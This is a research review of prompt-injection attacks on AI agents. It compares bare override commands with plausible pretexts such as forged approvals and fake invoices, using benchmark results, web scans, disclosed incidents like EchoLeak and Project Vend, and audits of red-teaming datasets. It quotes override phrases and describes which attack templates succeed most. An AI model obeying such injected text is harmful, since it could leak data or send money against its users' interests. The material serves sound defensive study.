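Averages across all 13 models could also hide a difference between weak and strong ones, as in the work by Hofer and colleagues, so Dziemian and colleagues ranked strategies separately for each model family. Imitated reasoning was among the most successful strategies against both the GPT and Claude models, and both were more susceptible to fake delimiters, which mimic the boundaries between parts of a conversation. Commands with a false identity therefore remained effective even against the more robust models.

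The GPT-5 results may conflict because the teams set up the model differently. Hofer and colleagues gave it a medium amount of reasoning before each answer, while the competition turned reasoning off for most models, including GPT-5. A model that can't produce its own reasoning might be easier to fool with forged reasoning. When the researchers reran successful attacks on Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, 35% worked without reasoning and 30% worked with it. That is a modest difference on one model, and nobody has tested whether it is larger for attacks that use forged reasoning.

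Commands also worked across the widest range of situations. The most widely successful template told the agent that it was in a simulation and gave it a fake control panel with rules to follow. With only small changes in wording, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Another template, a formal document that supposedly canceled the agent's normal guidelines, worked in eight scenarios. But an attacker with a single target doesn't need reusable text, and a search for such text will tend to find commands, because a false approval for one invoice makes no sense in a code repository.

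### Getting past a filter

*AttackEval* (Wang, 2026) compared ten categories of attack on a simulated email assistant. Wang wrote 25 prompts for each category and ran them through three increasingly strict filters. Against the strictest, direct overrides succeeded 24% of the time and attempts to give the assistant a new persona 12%. Flattery and promises of reward succeeded 48% of the time, and emotional appeals 44%. Encoded or otherwise disguised text succeeded most often, at 76%.

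In these figures, an attack counted as successful if the filter let it through. Nobody checked whether a model then obeyed it, so the higher rates for indirect attacks don't show that they work better on models than commands do. With no filter, every category had a success rate of 100% by definition. The filters also contained a list of typical override phrases, so overrides were bound to do badly. In the competition, where an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action, emotional appeals had the lowest success rate of all 27 strategies.

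Wang also estimates that disguised text combined with an emotional appeal would succeed 97.6% of the time. The formula treats the two attacks as independent and adds an assumed bonus of 4 to 14 percentage points for how well they complement each other, so the result isn't comparable to measured success rates. None of the ten categories centres on a false claim that the user or an organisation has authorised the act, so *AttackEval* provides little evidence about plausibility attacks in the strict sense.

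### Plain orders for small changes

The benchmark by Gong and colleagues varies the attacker's goal, but every injection is a bare order with no special template. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants to set up a recurring payment of 50. The unrelated order is to change the user's password. The two closely related orders are to start the payment a day late, which makes the result incorrect, and to pay 51, which the researchers class as harmful.

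The tests covered seven models, in versions available by late September 2026. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on AgentDojo tasks.

| Model | Unrelated goal | Related, incorrect | Related, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% |
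| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |

On this evidence, current models resist bare orders much less reliably when the requested action is close to the user's task. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never followed an unrelated order, but it made an error it was ordered to make in about a third of cases. The gap was even larger on a code-completion dataset, where unrelated orders never worked and orders for incorrect code worked in 56.6% of cases.

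Part of the gap in the agent tests may come from how Gong and colleagues measured success and filtered the goals. For related goals, an attack usually succeeded if the agent made the specified tool call with the right key arguments. For unrelated goals, they used AgentDojo's own checks, which examine the state of the accounts afterwards and can require several actions. They also removed related goals that another model couldn't carry out when told to, but didn't filter the unrelated goals this way. These problems affect the language tasks less, because a language model judged the text responses for both types of goal. In those tasks, attacks with related goals still succeeded more often on every model.

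Some related attacks would also do little damage. A payment that starts a day late is less serious than a stolen password. Attacks succeeded much less often when the related goal was one the researchers considered harmful. Claude Opus 5, for example, made requested errors in 19.2% of language tasks but produced harmful related results in only 4.1%, which was still higher than the 2.4% for unrelated goals.

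Comparisons between command attacks and plausibility attacks need to account for what each asks the agent to do. The story in a plausibility attack has to justify the requested act, so the act is usually close to the user's task. A typical command attack in a benchmark asks for something unrelated. If plausibility attacks succeed more often, the choice of act may explain more of the difference than the story does.

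### Other reasons a plausible attack might succeed

Adapting attacks to a specific model can also make them much more successful. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an early test of this. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using one set of AgentDojo office tasks, and tested them on another set. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the best new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings.

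CAISI gives no breakdown by wording, so the increase might have come from better commands, more plausible stories or both. But the test does show that adapting an attack can add 70 percentage points to its success rate, so it would be very unfair to compare an old, fixed override with a plausible email that someone has refined against the target. Extra attempts also raise the success rate. When CAISI ran each of five attacks 25 times, the average rose from 57% to 80% with no change in the text.

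The search by Hofer and colleagues partly avoids this problem, because both kinds of attack could adapt to GPT-5's responses. Success also depended heavily on which model wrote the attacks. Reusable injections succeeded against GPT-5 4.7% of the time when GPT-5 wrote them, but only 0.4% when the smaller GPT-5-mini did. A good plausible story may be harder to write than a good override, so a comparison could change if a more capable author wrote both.

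Length is a less convincing explanation. Plausible stories tend to be longer than overrides, and might influence the model more just by taking up more of its input. But when Hofer and colleagues surrounded the malicious request with random characters as a control, it did significantly worse than attacks their search had optimised. The rewritten reasoning passages also lost most of their effect, though they kept their arguments. Neither test compared a long command with an equally long plausible story, so they rule out only the simplest version of this explanation, that any extra text helps.

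Novelty is harder to rule out as an explanation. People have published override phrases since 2022, and developers can train models on them. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences rely largely on memorising such attacks, not on recognising where text came from. If so, a plausible story might work because the model hasn't seen one like it, and its advantage over override phrases would shrink once developers trained models on enough similar stories.

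A Microsoft experiment supports this, though it tested negotiation, not prompt injection. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues had one agent buy coffee beans from another. The seller valued each bean at $4 and the buyer at $8, so any price in between would benefit both. The researchers used 2,500 Wikipedia articles to generate about 30,000 odd bargaining tactics, such as citing an invented treaty on coffee prices or claiming a payment system couldn't process more than a certain amount. They counted a seller as vulnerable if it accepted less than $4.

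Sellers lost money in 0.2% of negotiations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.5% with GPT-5 and 17.1% with Qwen3-4B. When GPT-5 played both sides for 1,000 rounds without special tactics, neither side made a loss. Huang and colleagues observed that models handled familiar tactics well, including appeals to authority, by holding their price, making a counteroffer or identifying the tactic in their reasoning. The researchers suggest that the odd tactics worked because the models had never learned a response to them.

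No loss rate is reported for the familiar tactics, so the size of the difference is unknown. For GPT-5, the difference may be small, because an agent with a true loss rate of 0.3% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of no losses in 1,000 rounds. The line between odd and familiar tactics is also unclear, since citing an invented treaty is odd but is also a familiar appeal to authority.

Many of these odd claims wouldn't justify the sale even if they were true. If a buyer couldn't pay more than $3, the seller should keep beans it valued at $4. The tactic therefore fails the truth test for a plausibility attack, yet it sometimes worked. This result and the absurd reasons in the study of role confusion suggest that an attack doesn't always need a believable story to succeed. Unfamiliar wording or a convincing imitation of the right format may sometimes be enough.

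### What a clean experiment would hold fixed

A fair comparison of the two kinds of attack would use the same model, reasoning setting, user task and attacker's goal. In the email example, every version would try to get the file sent to the same address. One version would give a bare order, and another would add an explicit override. A third would make a false claim that would authorise the act if true, and a fourth would combine the override with the claim. Comparing the versions with and without the claim would measure the effect of plausibility, and doing the same for the override would measure the effect of open conflict.

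The attack would also have to appear in the same place, and the researchers would have to confirm that the agent read it. Rashidi found that attacks succeeded 60% of the time in the first tool result, 20% in the second and 10% in the third. Most of the attacks that failed in the later positions did so because the agent finished its task before reaching them, so those failures aren't evidence that it resisted. Researchers would need to report these cases separately.

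*AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work in simulated office environments, separately labels where each attack enters and how it tries to persuade the agent. Researchers can therefore compare persuasion strategies at the same entry point. But the benchmark may not include every combination, and each attack gets only one main strategy label even if it uses several. An experiment would have to create all the combinations deliberately.

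Length and authorship are fairly easy to match. The same person or model could write every version, and the researchers could pad the shorter ones with harmless material that suits the document. One round should use fixed texts, and another should give the attacker the same number of attempts to improve each version. Familiarity is the hardest to control, because models have seen so many overrides. Researchers could include well-known pretexts, such as an urgent request from the boss, alongside newly invented overrides, and check whether the older attacks of both kinds succeed less often.

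The experiment should also include legitimate requests that closely resemble the attacks. Command attacks usually have no such counterpart, so even when both kinds of attack succeed equally often, stopping one kind may require an agent to refuse more legitimate work than stopping the other.

All of this would take far more trials than most studies have run. Rashidi calculated that an experiment needs about 28 trials per wording to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 25%. On a frontier model, the rates might be closer to 4% and 2%. For those rates, the same formula gives about 1,140 trials per wording, or more than 4,500 for the four versions of the email, not counting trials for adaptive attacks or legitimate twins.

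## What attackers have used against deployed agents

Most of the prompt injections that researchers have found outside the laboratory are crude commands, and few of them seem to work. OpenAI said in March 2026 that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. Both can be true if the most common attacks rarely succeed. For example, if 99 of every 100 planted texts are commands that work once in 1,000 attempts, and the other is a pretext that works half the time, pretexts would account for more than 80% of successful attacks.

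### Scans of the open web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as variations on "ignore previous instructions", and then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They found another 3,312 injections through two services that index internet-connected servers.

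Of these 15,387 injections, 99% were direct commands to replace the model's current task. People often copied the same text, and 54 templates account for 95% of the total. The most common template, which appeared 3,504 times, was a command for the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. The table shows the injections' apparent purposes, with some injections counted under more than one.

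| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyrighted content | 4,093 |
| Detecting bots | 3,096 |
| Overriding the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, person or website | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Site operators added about 81% of the Common Crawl injections to their own sites, and many wanted to keep AI companies from copying their content. The scan is therefore better evidence of how website owners address AI systems than of how criminals do.

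Khodayari and colleagues tested whether such text works by sampling 100 different injections and having 13 models summarise the pages containing them, in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, when small models received the page as plain text, which removes the signs that an author has hidden a passage from human readers. Closed-source models complied 0.6% of the time and pointed out the injection in a quarter of runs. Some of the low rates may be due to pages that were too long for the model, since about a fifth of the full-HTML runs ended in an error. The models also had no tools, so the test doesn't show whether a deployed agent would have done anything harmful.

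Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) reports a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, based on repeated scans of the same archive. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could have been from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Its researchers also searched for well-known phrases, then used Gemini and human reviewers to discard harmless matches. They mostly found individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks. Few attackers had adopted the data-theft techniques that security researchers published in 2025.

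*Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Palo Alto Networks' security research team, Unit 42, classifies 85.2% of the jailbreak methods in its data as "social engineering". The team applies that label to claims of a special developer mode, requests to play an AI without rules, and even an order to ignore all previous instructions and print the word "cabbage" five million times. The figure is therefore very weak evidence of how common pretexts are, and it doesn't contradict this picture.

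One of Unit 42's cases combined a command with a pretext. A scammer hid text in an advertisement for "military glasses" to influence AI systems that review advertisements. The scammer tried to replace the reviewer's instructions and falsely claimed that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement. If that claim had been true, approving the advertisement could have been correct. The page contained 24 injection attempts in various disguises. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled a deployed reviewer.

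*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani of the security company Forcepoint, is a smaller collection. Most of the ten payloads simply order the agent to do something, such as send $5,000 through PayPal or delete what looks like a backup folder. A few add a thin cover story, such as a supposed security assessment that requires the agent to open a site's administration page. Sewani doesn't identify any agent that obeyed. The PayPal order is also among Unit 42's examples, so adding up the cases in such reports would count some attacks twice.

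### A licence fee, a false website and a phishing email

In July 2026, the security company Zscaler reported a more convincing attempt to take money from agents. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a page of fake documentation for a Python library that the attacker had optimised to rank high in search results. In hidden text, the attacker blamed an error on a missing licence and offered a $3 developer key to fix it.

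This pretext creates hardly any open conflict with the user's task. Programmers sometimes have to buy licences, so if the story were true and the user had allowed the agent to spend small sums, the purchase would be part of the job. If the user had delegated only the coding, the agent would exceed its authority by paying, even for a real licence.

Zscaler built its own agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models in a sandbox. Four paid: two older Llama models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It is unknown whether any agent outside the test paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but SC Media reports that they didn't match the small sum on the page. The page also accepted cards, and card payments don't appear in a public ledger. A Zscaler director told SC Media that the attacker may have kept the price low to avoid fraud alerts and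 stay within agents' spending limits.

The second campaign combined both kinds of attack. The attacker built a page that looked like DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and hid text in it. In that text, the attacker first told models to ignore earlier directions, then claimed that the fake address was DeBank's verified site and told models to rank it first. If the address had been genuine, an agent looking for DeBank would have been right to recommend it.

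In Zscaler's tests, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when it had other web sources but not the official DeBank site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it had no other sources. None of the 26 models accepted it when they also had the official site for comparison. Zscaler reports no test of the same page without the hidden text, so the two models may have been deceived by the imitation itself rather than by the order or the claims in the injection.

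Attackers can also use an AI assistant to make a pretext more convincing to the assistant's user. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign that the email security company Barracuda analysed in October. The email looked like internal correspondence and carried a password-protected attachment, with the password in the text. Opening the attachment would lead to malware or stolen credentials. Hidden instructions in the email could make an AI assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox.

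In another example from Barracuda, an attacker hid an order in an invoice email. The assistant was to add a "priority action" to its summary, telling the employee to change a supplier's payment details. This is a command attack on the assistant, because nothing in the invoice would justify inventing a task. For the employee, it is a convincing pretext, because it appears in the assistant's own summary and doesn't come from a stranger. According to Mascellino, Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, and the report mentions no assistant that obeyed.

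### The email about employee records

OpenAI supports its claim about social engineering with one email, which outside security researchers reported to the company in 2025. The attacker wrote as a colleague following up on a restructuring meeting and listed ordinary tasks such as finalising job descriptions and checking budgets with the finance department. One task was to find an employee's name and address. Further down, the attacker claimed that the reader's assistant had "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles from approved systems and should submit the details to a compliance service, at an address that belonged to the attacker.

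The email worked in half of OpenAI's tests when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails and check every source that could supply information about a new employee process. This is a plausibility attack, because a company could authorise an assistant to look up staff records in this way. The user's request also made the attack easier, because consulting another source looked like what the user wanted. The success rate might be much lower if the user only asked for a summary of the inbox.

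OpenAI doesn't say how many tests it ran, how many attacks it has seen, how many of those were commands or how often each kind succeeded. It does say that the attacks it knows of on ChatGPT typically try to extract private information from a conversation, and that most fail because the model refuses. Its claim about effectiveness is therefore a judgement that outsiders can't check, though OpenAI has unusually good access to the evidence.

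It also concerns attacks on products that OpenAI has already trained to resist overrides. If training stops most commands, pretexts will make up a larger share of successful attacks, even if they work no better than before. A command might still be the most effective attack on a model without that training.

### EchoLeak, a GitHub issue and a shop run by Claude

Some of the best-known cases come from researchers and testers who made a real product misbehave. These cases show that an attack can work, but not that criminals use it.

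In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. The researchers sent an email from outside the target company. When an employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email and leak private data through the address of an image, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

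The researchers worded the email as instructions for its human recipient and never mentioned AI, which helped it get past Microsoft's prompt injection filter. The wording also made it look much more like business correspondence than an override does. But even if everything in it had been true, an outsider would not have been entitled to the company's private data, so under the truth test it was a command attack in ordinary office language. A classifier that relies on tone could easily mistake it for a plausibility attack.

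The GitHub case, which the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated in May 2025, is closer to a pretext. GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code, and anyone can post an "issue", a bug report or request, on a public project. The researchers posted an issue that presented publishing information from the owner's private projects as a way to get the owner more recognition, and added that the owner didn't care about privacy. They then had an agent look through the project's open issues, and it copied information from the private projects into a public one. The claim about privacy is a false consent. If it had been true, publishing the information might have been acceptable, though a careful agent would have asked the owner first.

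Project Vend, an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run a small shop, shows how people manipulate an agent in conversation. The attacks were direct and came from staff and invited testers. Anthropic's employees persuaded the first version to give out discount codes. In a later trial in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, reporters reportedly convinced the agent that it was a Soviet vending machine, told it that charging for goods broke a company rule, and forged documents from a board meeting. The shop ended up giving away its stock.

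The forged documents and the invented rule are plausibility attacks, because a shop manager should follow a real board decision or company policy. The Soviet identity is harder to classify as one, because the agent's owners would still have wanted it to make a profit. Prolonged conversation may also have helped, because the reporters could watch how the agent responded and try another story, as Hofer and colleagues' automated attacker did.

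### Why the record contains so many commands

The web scans can't show that attackers prefer commands, because they searched for the wording of commands. Sewani's ten cases came from a system that looked for four phrases, each of which either gave an order to ignore instructions or explicitly addressed a language model. Khodayari and colleagues used thousands of phrases, but built them from patterns such as overrides and changes of role, so a page would almost have to contain a command to enter their data. They acknowledge that the search may miss implicit attacks and call their count a lower bound on explicit ones.

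Even a large number of pretexts could nearly disappear in such a search. Let s be the true share of pretexts among all attacks, and let a scan detect a fraction f of the pretexts and g of the commands. The share of pretexts among the attacks it finds is

sf / (sf + (1 − s)g).

Suppose half of all attacks are pretexts, and the scan finds 90% of the commands but only 1% of the pretexts. Pretexts would then make up only about 1.1% of its results, and a reader would conclude that 99% of attacks are commands. The scan could also produce that 99% if the web contained hardly any pretexts, and its results can't show which is the case.

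Searching for pretexts directly would be much harder. Scanners for override phrases already have to separate attacks from security articles that quote them, but a reviewer can usually tell the two apart by reading the page. Unit 42, for example, opens its article by asking AI agents not to follow the commands it describes. To recognise a forged invoice or a false approval, the reviewer would need to know whether the supplier changed banks or the manager agreed. OpenAI similarly argues that filters have to detect a lie, often without the necessary context.

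Where attackers place injections adds to the bias. An attacker who wants an agent to pay a false invoice has a reason to send it to a company that pays invoices, and public web archives don't contain private email. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and pages that require a login. A site could also show its injection only to visitors that look like AI agents, and an ordinary crawler would miss it.

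Successful pretexts are also less likely to be discovered. If an agent answers a request for a summary with random numbers, the user notices at once. If it pays a forged invoice, its log shows a normal payment that the user asked for, and the company may learn of the fraud only when the real supplier asks for its money. Even then, investigators might blame a hacked mailbox or a careless employee. A lack of confirmed thefts through pretexts is therefore weak evidence that such thefts don't happen.

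Other pressures make elaborate attacks more likely to be reported. Researchers get more credit for a new technique than for another override, so disclosed cases such as EchoLeak tend to be ingenious. Security companies sell protection against the threats they describe, so they have a reason to choose alarming examples. Neither the scans nor the disclosures are close to a random sample of attacks.

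A less biased record would start from what agents did rather than from suspicious phrases. An operator could randomly sample consequential actions, such as payments to new accounts or files sent outside the company, check each with the person responsible, and trace the unauthorised ones to the text that led to them. This would catch successful pretexts and successful commands equally well, but would miss every attack that failed.

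## What red-teaming datasets contain and whether commands are overweighted

Nobody has a representative sample of real attacks, so researchers mostly test agents on red-teaming datasets, collections of attacks written for a benchmark or gathered from a competition. If these datasets contain too many commands, an agent could do well on them and still pay a forged invoice. Two audits from late 2026 describe what the datasets contain, although neither sorts the attacks into commands and plausibility attacks.

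### Twenty datasets merged into one

Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets released between 2022 and 2026. After they removed exact duplicates, which made up almost half of the records, 444,498 attack texts remained. About 94% of these came from public competitions and games, not from benchmarks. Almost 222,000 came from Gandalf and Mosscap, two games by the security company Lakera in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a secret. Some of the submissions aren't attacks.

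The total therefore mostly reflects how many people played these games. To compare how attackers build their texts, Damianakis and Psounis labelled templates instead. A template is the reusable wording of an attack, with a placeholder for the attacker's request. They labelled all 4,663 templates from thirteen benchmarks and a random sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, the public challenge to attack an email assistant.

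Claude Opus 5.5 assigned the labels and quoted the words that justified each one. One of the two researchers then labelled 300 templates without seeing the model's answers, and agreed with it on 97.7% of decisions about whether a class applied. They agreed less on the 34 finer techniques, where 56% of templates received identical sets of labels.

### The mix in each benchmark

Five of the benchmarks test agents that use tools: ASB (Agent Security Bench), InjecAgent, AgentDojo, AgentDyn and Agent-SafetyBench. Another five put attacks into documents, web pages or emails: BrowseSafe, TaskTracker, SEP, PIArena and the examples from Greshake and colleagues. CyberSecEval, Open-Prompt-Injection and Perez and Ribeiro's PromptInject are more general. The table shows the percentage of each source's templates that belong to each of the six PIAtlas classes, and a template can belong to several.

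| Source | Templates | Instruction manipulation | Structural spoofing | Obfuscation | Social engineering | Scenario framing | Output coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | 2,000 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AgentDojo | 36 | 100 | 94 | 8 | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 24 | 96 | 29 | 13 | 33 | 67 | 71 |
| AgentDyn | 11 | 100 | 82 | 9 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
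| BrowseSafe | 1,079 | 99 | 33 | 5 | 82 | 51 | 5 |
| TaskTracker | 730 | 100 | 23 | 12 | 28 | 1 | 0 |
| SEP | 544 | 100 | 16 | 12 | 28 | 1 | 0 |
| PIArena | 495 | 97 | 42 | 15 | 40 | 4 | 57 |
| Greshake and colleagues | 20 | 100 | 85 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| CyberSecEval | 154 | 92 | 13 | 18 | 27 | 26 | 14 |
| Open-Prompt-Injection | 19 | 100 | 84 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PromptInject | 5 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
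| **All benchmarks** | 4,663 | 99 | 35 | 5 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| **LLMail-Inject sample** | 4,000 | 99 | 76 | 69 | 67 | 4 | 12 |

Developers often evaluate defences on ASB, InjecAgent, AgentDojo or AgentDyn, which each cover only two to four of the six classes. None of these four datasets contains a template that asks the agent to play a role or act in an invented world. Twenty of the 24 templates in Agent-SafetyBench, which seems to cover all six classes, are jailbreaks rather than injections.

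Instruction manipulation appears in 99% of the benchmark templates, but not all of these are necessarily command attacks. The class also includes malicious steps that pose as part of the user's task, and templates that fit no other class go into it by default.

The techniques within the class are more informative. But plain commands are also partly a default, because the placeholder for the attacker's request counts as one unless the surrounding text embeds, rewords or hides it. The override technique is the clearest sign of a command attack because it requires an explicit attempt to cancel or outrank earlier instructions.

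Damianakis and Psounis used software to group the 4,663 templates by how similar their wording was, and named the most common techniques in each group. This gives a rough picture of the techniques:

| Most common techniques in the group | Templates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Plain commands, overrides and emphasis only (four groups) | 2,442 | 52% |
| Plain commands, overrides and emphasis, with claims of authority | 968 | 21% |
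| Plain commands and emphasis, with invented earlier dialogue | 400 | 9% |
| Steps embedded in the user's task, with claims of authority | 182 | 4% |
| Overrides and emphasis, with pretexts and fiction | 117 | 3% |
| Standing rules for the agent, with claims of authority and a forced format | 51 | 1% |
| No common pattern | 503 | 11% |

The fourth row is the closest to a plausibility attack, and it accounts for only 4% of the templates. The count is approximate because individual templates can differ from their group's usual pattern, but most benchmark templates appear to be commands.

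The size of that majority depends on what one counts, because counting templates gives the most weight to whichever benchmark has the most variations of a sentence. ASB supplies 43% of the benchmark templates, but they are only five fixed wordings combined with 400 tool names, and none uses social engineering. Without ASB, the share of templates that use social engineering rises from 29% to about 52%. Many of those templates come from BrowseSafe, and if it is also excluded, the share falls to about 31%.

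A high share of social engineering doesn't necessarily mean that a benchmark contains many plausibility attacks either. AgentDojo's 89% comes from its standard message, in which the attacker poses as the user. Under the truth test, that message is a command with a false identity. Classifying it as a plausibility attack instead would change AgentDojo from a benchmark of commands into one made up mostly of plausibility attacks.

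### What people tried when they could adapt

LLMail-Inject shows how attackers adapt to defences. Participants sent emails to a simulated assistant and revised them after seeing how it reacted. The assistant's defences included classifiers that detect injections, marks that set untrusted text apart, a check for drift from the user's task, and a second model acting as a judge. Chang and colleagues counted 208,095 unique submissions across the competition's four scenarios. The merged corpus contains 148,514 of these texts after deduplication, and 1.4% of those achieved the attacker's goal.

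Damianakis and Psounis used the 300 templates that a person had checked to correct the class shares for labelling errors. Obfuscation (encoding, translation, rewording and burying a request in filler) differed most, at 63% in LLMail-Inject compared with 5% in the benchmarks. Structural spoofing, in which the attacker imitates the markers of a trusted source, was at 76% compared with 34%. Social engineering showed a smaller gap, at 59% compared with 28%.

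Adaptive attackers therefore relied more on disguise and forged sources than on social pressure or false justifications. This may be because several of the defences they faced checked for suspicious text, so changing how an order looked helped them a lot. Against an assistant that relied only on its own judgement, attackers might have turned to more convincing stories.

The participants also combined methods much more often. About three quarters of the competition templates used three or more classes, compared with a fifth of the benchmark templates. An attacker might write an email that forges a system message, claims an approval inside it and rewords the request to get past a filter. Counting such an email as only a command or only a plausible request would be misleading.

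These shares describe attempted attacks, nearly all of which failed. The sample came from roughly the first half of the competition's first phase and included unusually many emails that got the assistant to use its email tool. It also mixed attacks on weak and strong defences. Damianakis and Psounis recommend that other researchers check the result on other adaptive competitions.

They also recommend that benchmarks include adaptive attacks and more templates with obfuscation, scenario framing and output coercion, but they don't list social engineering. They ask for more scenario framing even though it was already more common in the benchmarks than in the competition, because the aim is to test every class of attack rather than match the proportions attackers use.

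### What nine benchmarks leave out

Chang and colleagues considered the user's task as well as the attack. They examined AgentDojo, LLMail-Inject and seven other benchmarks:

- IPIArena uses attacks from the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues.
- WASP and StepJack test agents that operate graphical interfaces, and StepJack splits each attack across several pieces of content.
- AgentPI focuses on attacks that manipulate the data an agent works with.
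- DualView tests malicious text that has reached a source the system trusts.
- Sleeper Memory and Trojan Hippo test attacks that plant something in an agent's memory for later.

The split between on-topic and off-topic attacks varies considerably across the four settings of the AgentDojo benchmark. Sleeper Memory's attacks are unrelated to the user's request. Trojan Hippo's attacks count as off-topic in the session where the attacker plants them, but they activate later when the user raises a related subject. Chang and colleagues chose AgentPI partly because it includes on-topic attacks and attacks that change only the content of an action, both less common elsewhere.

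An on-topic attack can still be a blunt order, so this split doesn't separate commands from plausibility attacks. But a plausibility attack uses a false situation to justify an act, and that act usually has to be close to the user's task. A benchmark with few on-topic attacks therefore probably has few plausibility attacks.

Chang and colleagues then checked which properties appear together. Their taxonomy has nine dimensions with two categories each, such as hidden or visible, and conditional or unconditional. Each of the 36 pairs of dimensions allows four combinations of categories, for a total of 144. Of these, 19 (13.2%) appeared in none of the nine benchmarks. Most of the missing combinations joined two of the less common categories, such as hidden text that also alters the agent's memory. Of the 36 combinations of this kind, 15 were missing, compared with 4 of the other 108.

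A combination counts as covered if it appears even once, so a dataset with 999 commands and one forged invoice would cover both kinds of attack. The 13% figure therefore shows that some attacks have gone untested, but not that commands are overweighted.

To see whether the gaps matter, Chang and colleagues took the 40 user tasks in AgentDojo's office setting and paired each with a randomly chosen attack. They then had GPT-5.6-Terra write a variant of each case. Each variant had to be on-topic, take effect only under a stated condition, and change the content of an action without adding a new one. The model produced an acceptable variant for 35 cases on the first attempt and for the other five within three attempts. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on three models with no added defence.

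| Model | Original cases | Generated cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 25% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 45% |

The attack variants succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna seven times in 40, which is unlikely to be chance. But Chang and colleagues chose this model partly because it had resisted all the original attacks, so the success rate against it could only rise. The variants also succeeded more often than the originals against the other two models, which is better evidence. It is unclear which change was responsible, because the variants differed from the originals in several ways at once and sometimes had new user tasks and success criteria.

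The variants didn't need a believable story. In one of the generator's examples, the attacker asks the agent to add a sentence to its answer giving the attacker's address as a support contact. The experiment shows that a model can resist every attack in a sample from a standard benchmark and fail on slightly different ones, but it doesn't show that the benchmark lacked plausible attacks.

### What the right mix would be

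The argument that datasets overweight commands depends on three premises: that datasets contain mostly commands, that they should contain a different mix, and that the mismatch leads people to wrong conclusions. The audits make the first premise likely for benchmarks, but not for competitions, where most attacks combine several methods. The right mix depends on what the dataset is meant to represent.

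A dataset could represent the attacks that people send, the attacks that succeed, or the attacks that do the most harm. For each kind of attack, let f be its share of all attacks sent, p its success rate, and L the average loss when it succeeds. Its weight in the dataset would then be f, fp or fpL, respectively. Suppose that 90% of attacks are commands that succeed 1% of the time, and 10% are plausibility attacks that succeed 20% of the time and cause three times the average loss of a successful command.

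| What the dataset represents | Weight of commands | Weight of plausibility attacks | Right share of plausibility attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks sent | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Successful attacks | 0.9 | 2.0 | 69% |
| Harm | 0.9 | 6.0 | 87% |

Given the same facts, a dataset that is 90% commands has exactly the right mix for the first purpose and far too many commands for the other two, so anyone who calls commands overweighted has to specify the purpose. The real values of f, p and L are also uncertain.

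The available evidence doesn't suggest that red-teaming datasets contain too many commands, if the aim is to match what attackers send. Scans of the open web have found almost only commands, though Google and Khodayari et al. searched for known injection patterns, which would miss most pretexts. The right mix also depends on the agent. An agent that browses public websites will meet many crude overrides, while false invoices are a more likely threat to one that pays suppliers.

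Studies conflict on which attacks succeed against current models. Forged documents worked better than overrides when Hofer and colleagues attacked GPT-5, but overrides and claimed justifications succeeded about equally often in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues. If the two rates are that close, weighting attacks by success would barely change the mix of the two types. There is stronger evidence that models fail more often when the attacker adapts or asks for something close to the user's task. Fixed commands to do something unrelated are therefore a poor sample of successful attacks, even if commands in general are a fair one.

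A dataset made only of attacks that beat this year's models will also make those models look worse than they are against a typical attacker. It will go out of date as soon as developers fix the weaknesses it contains.

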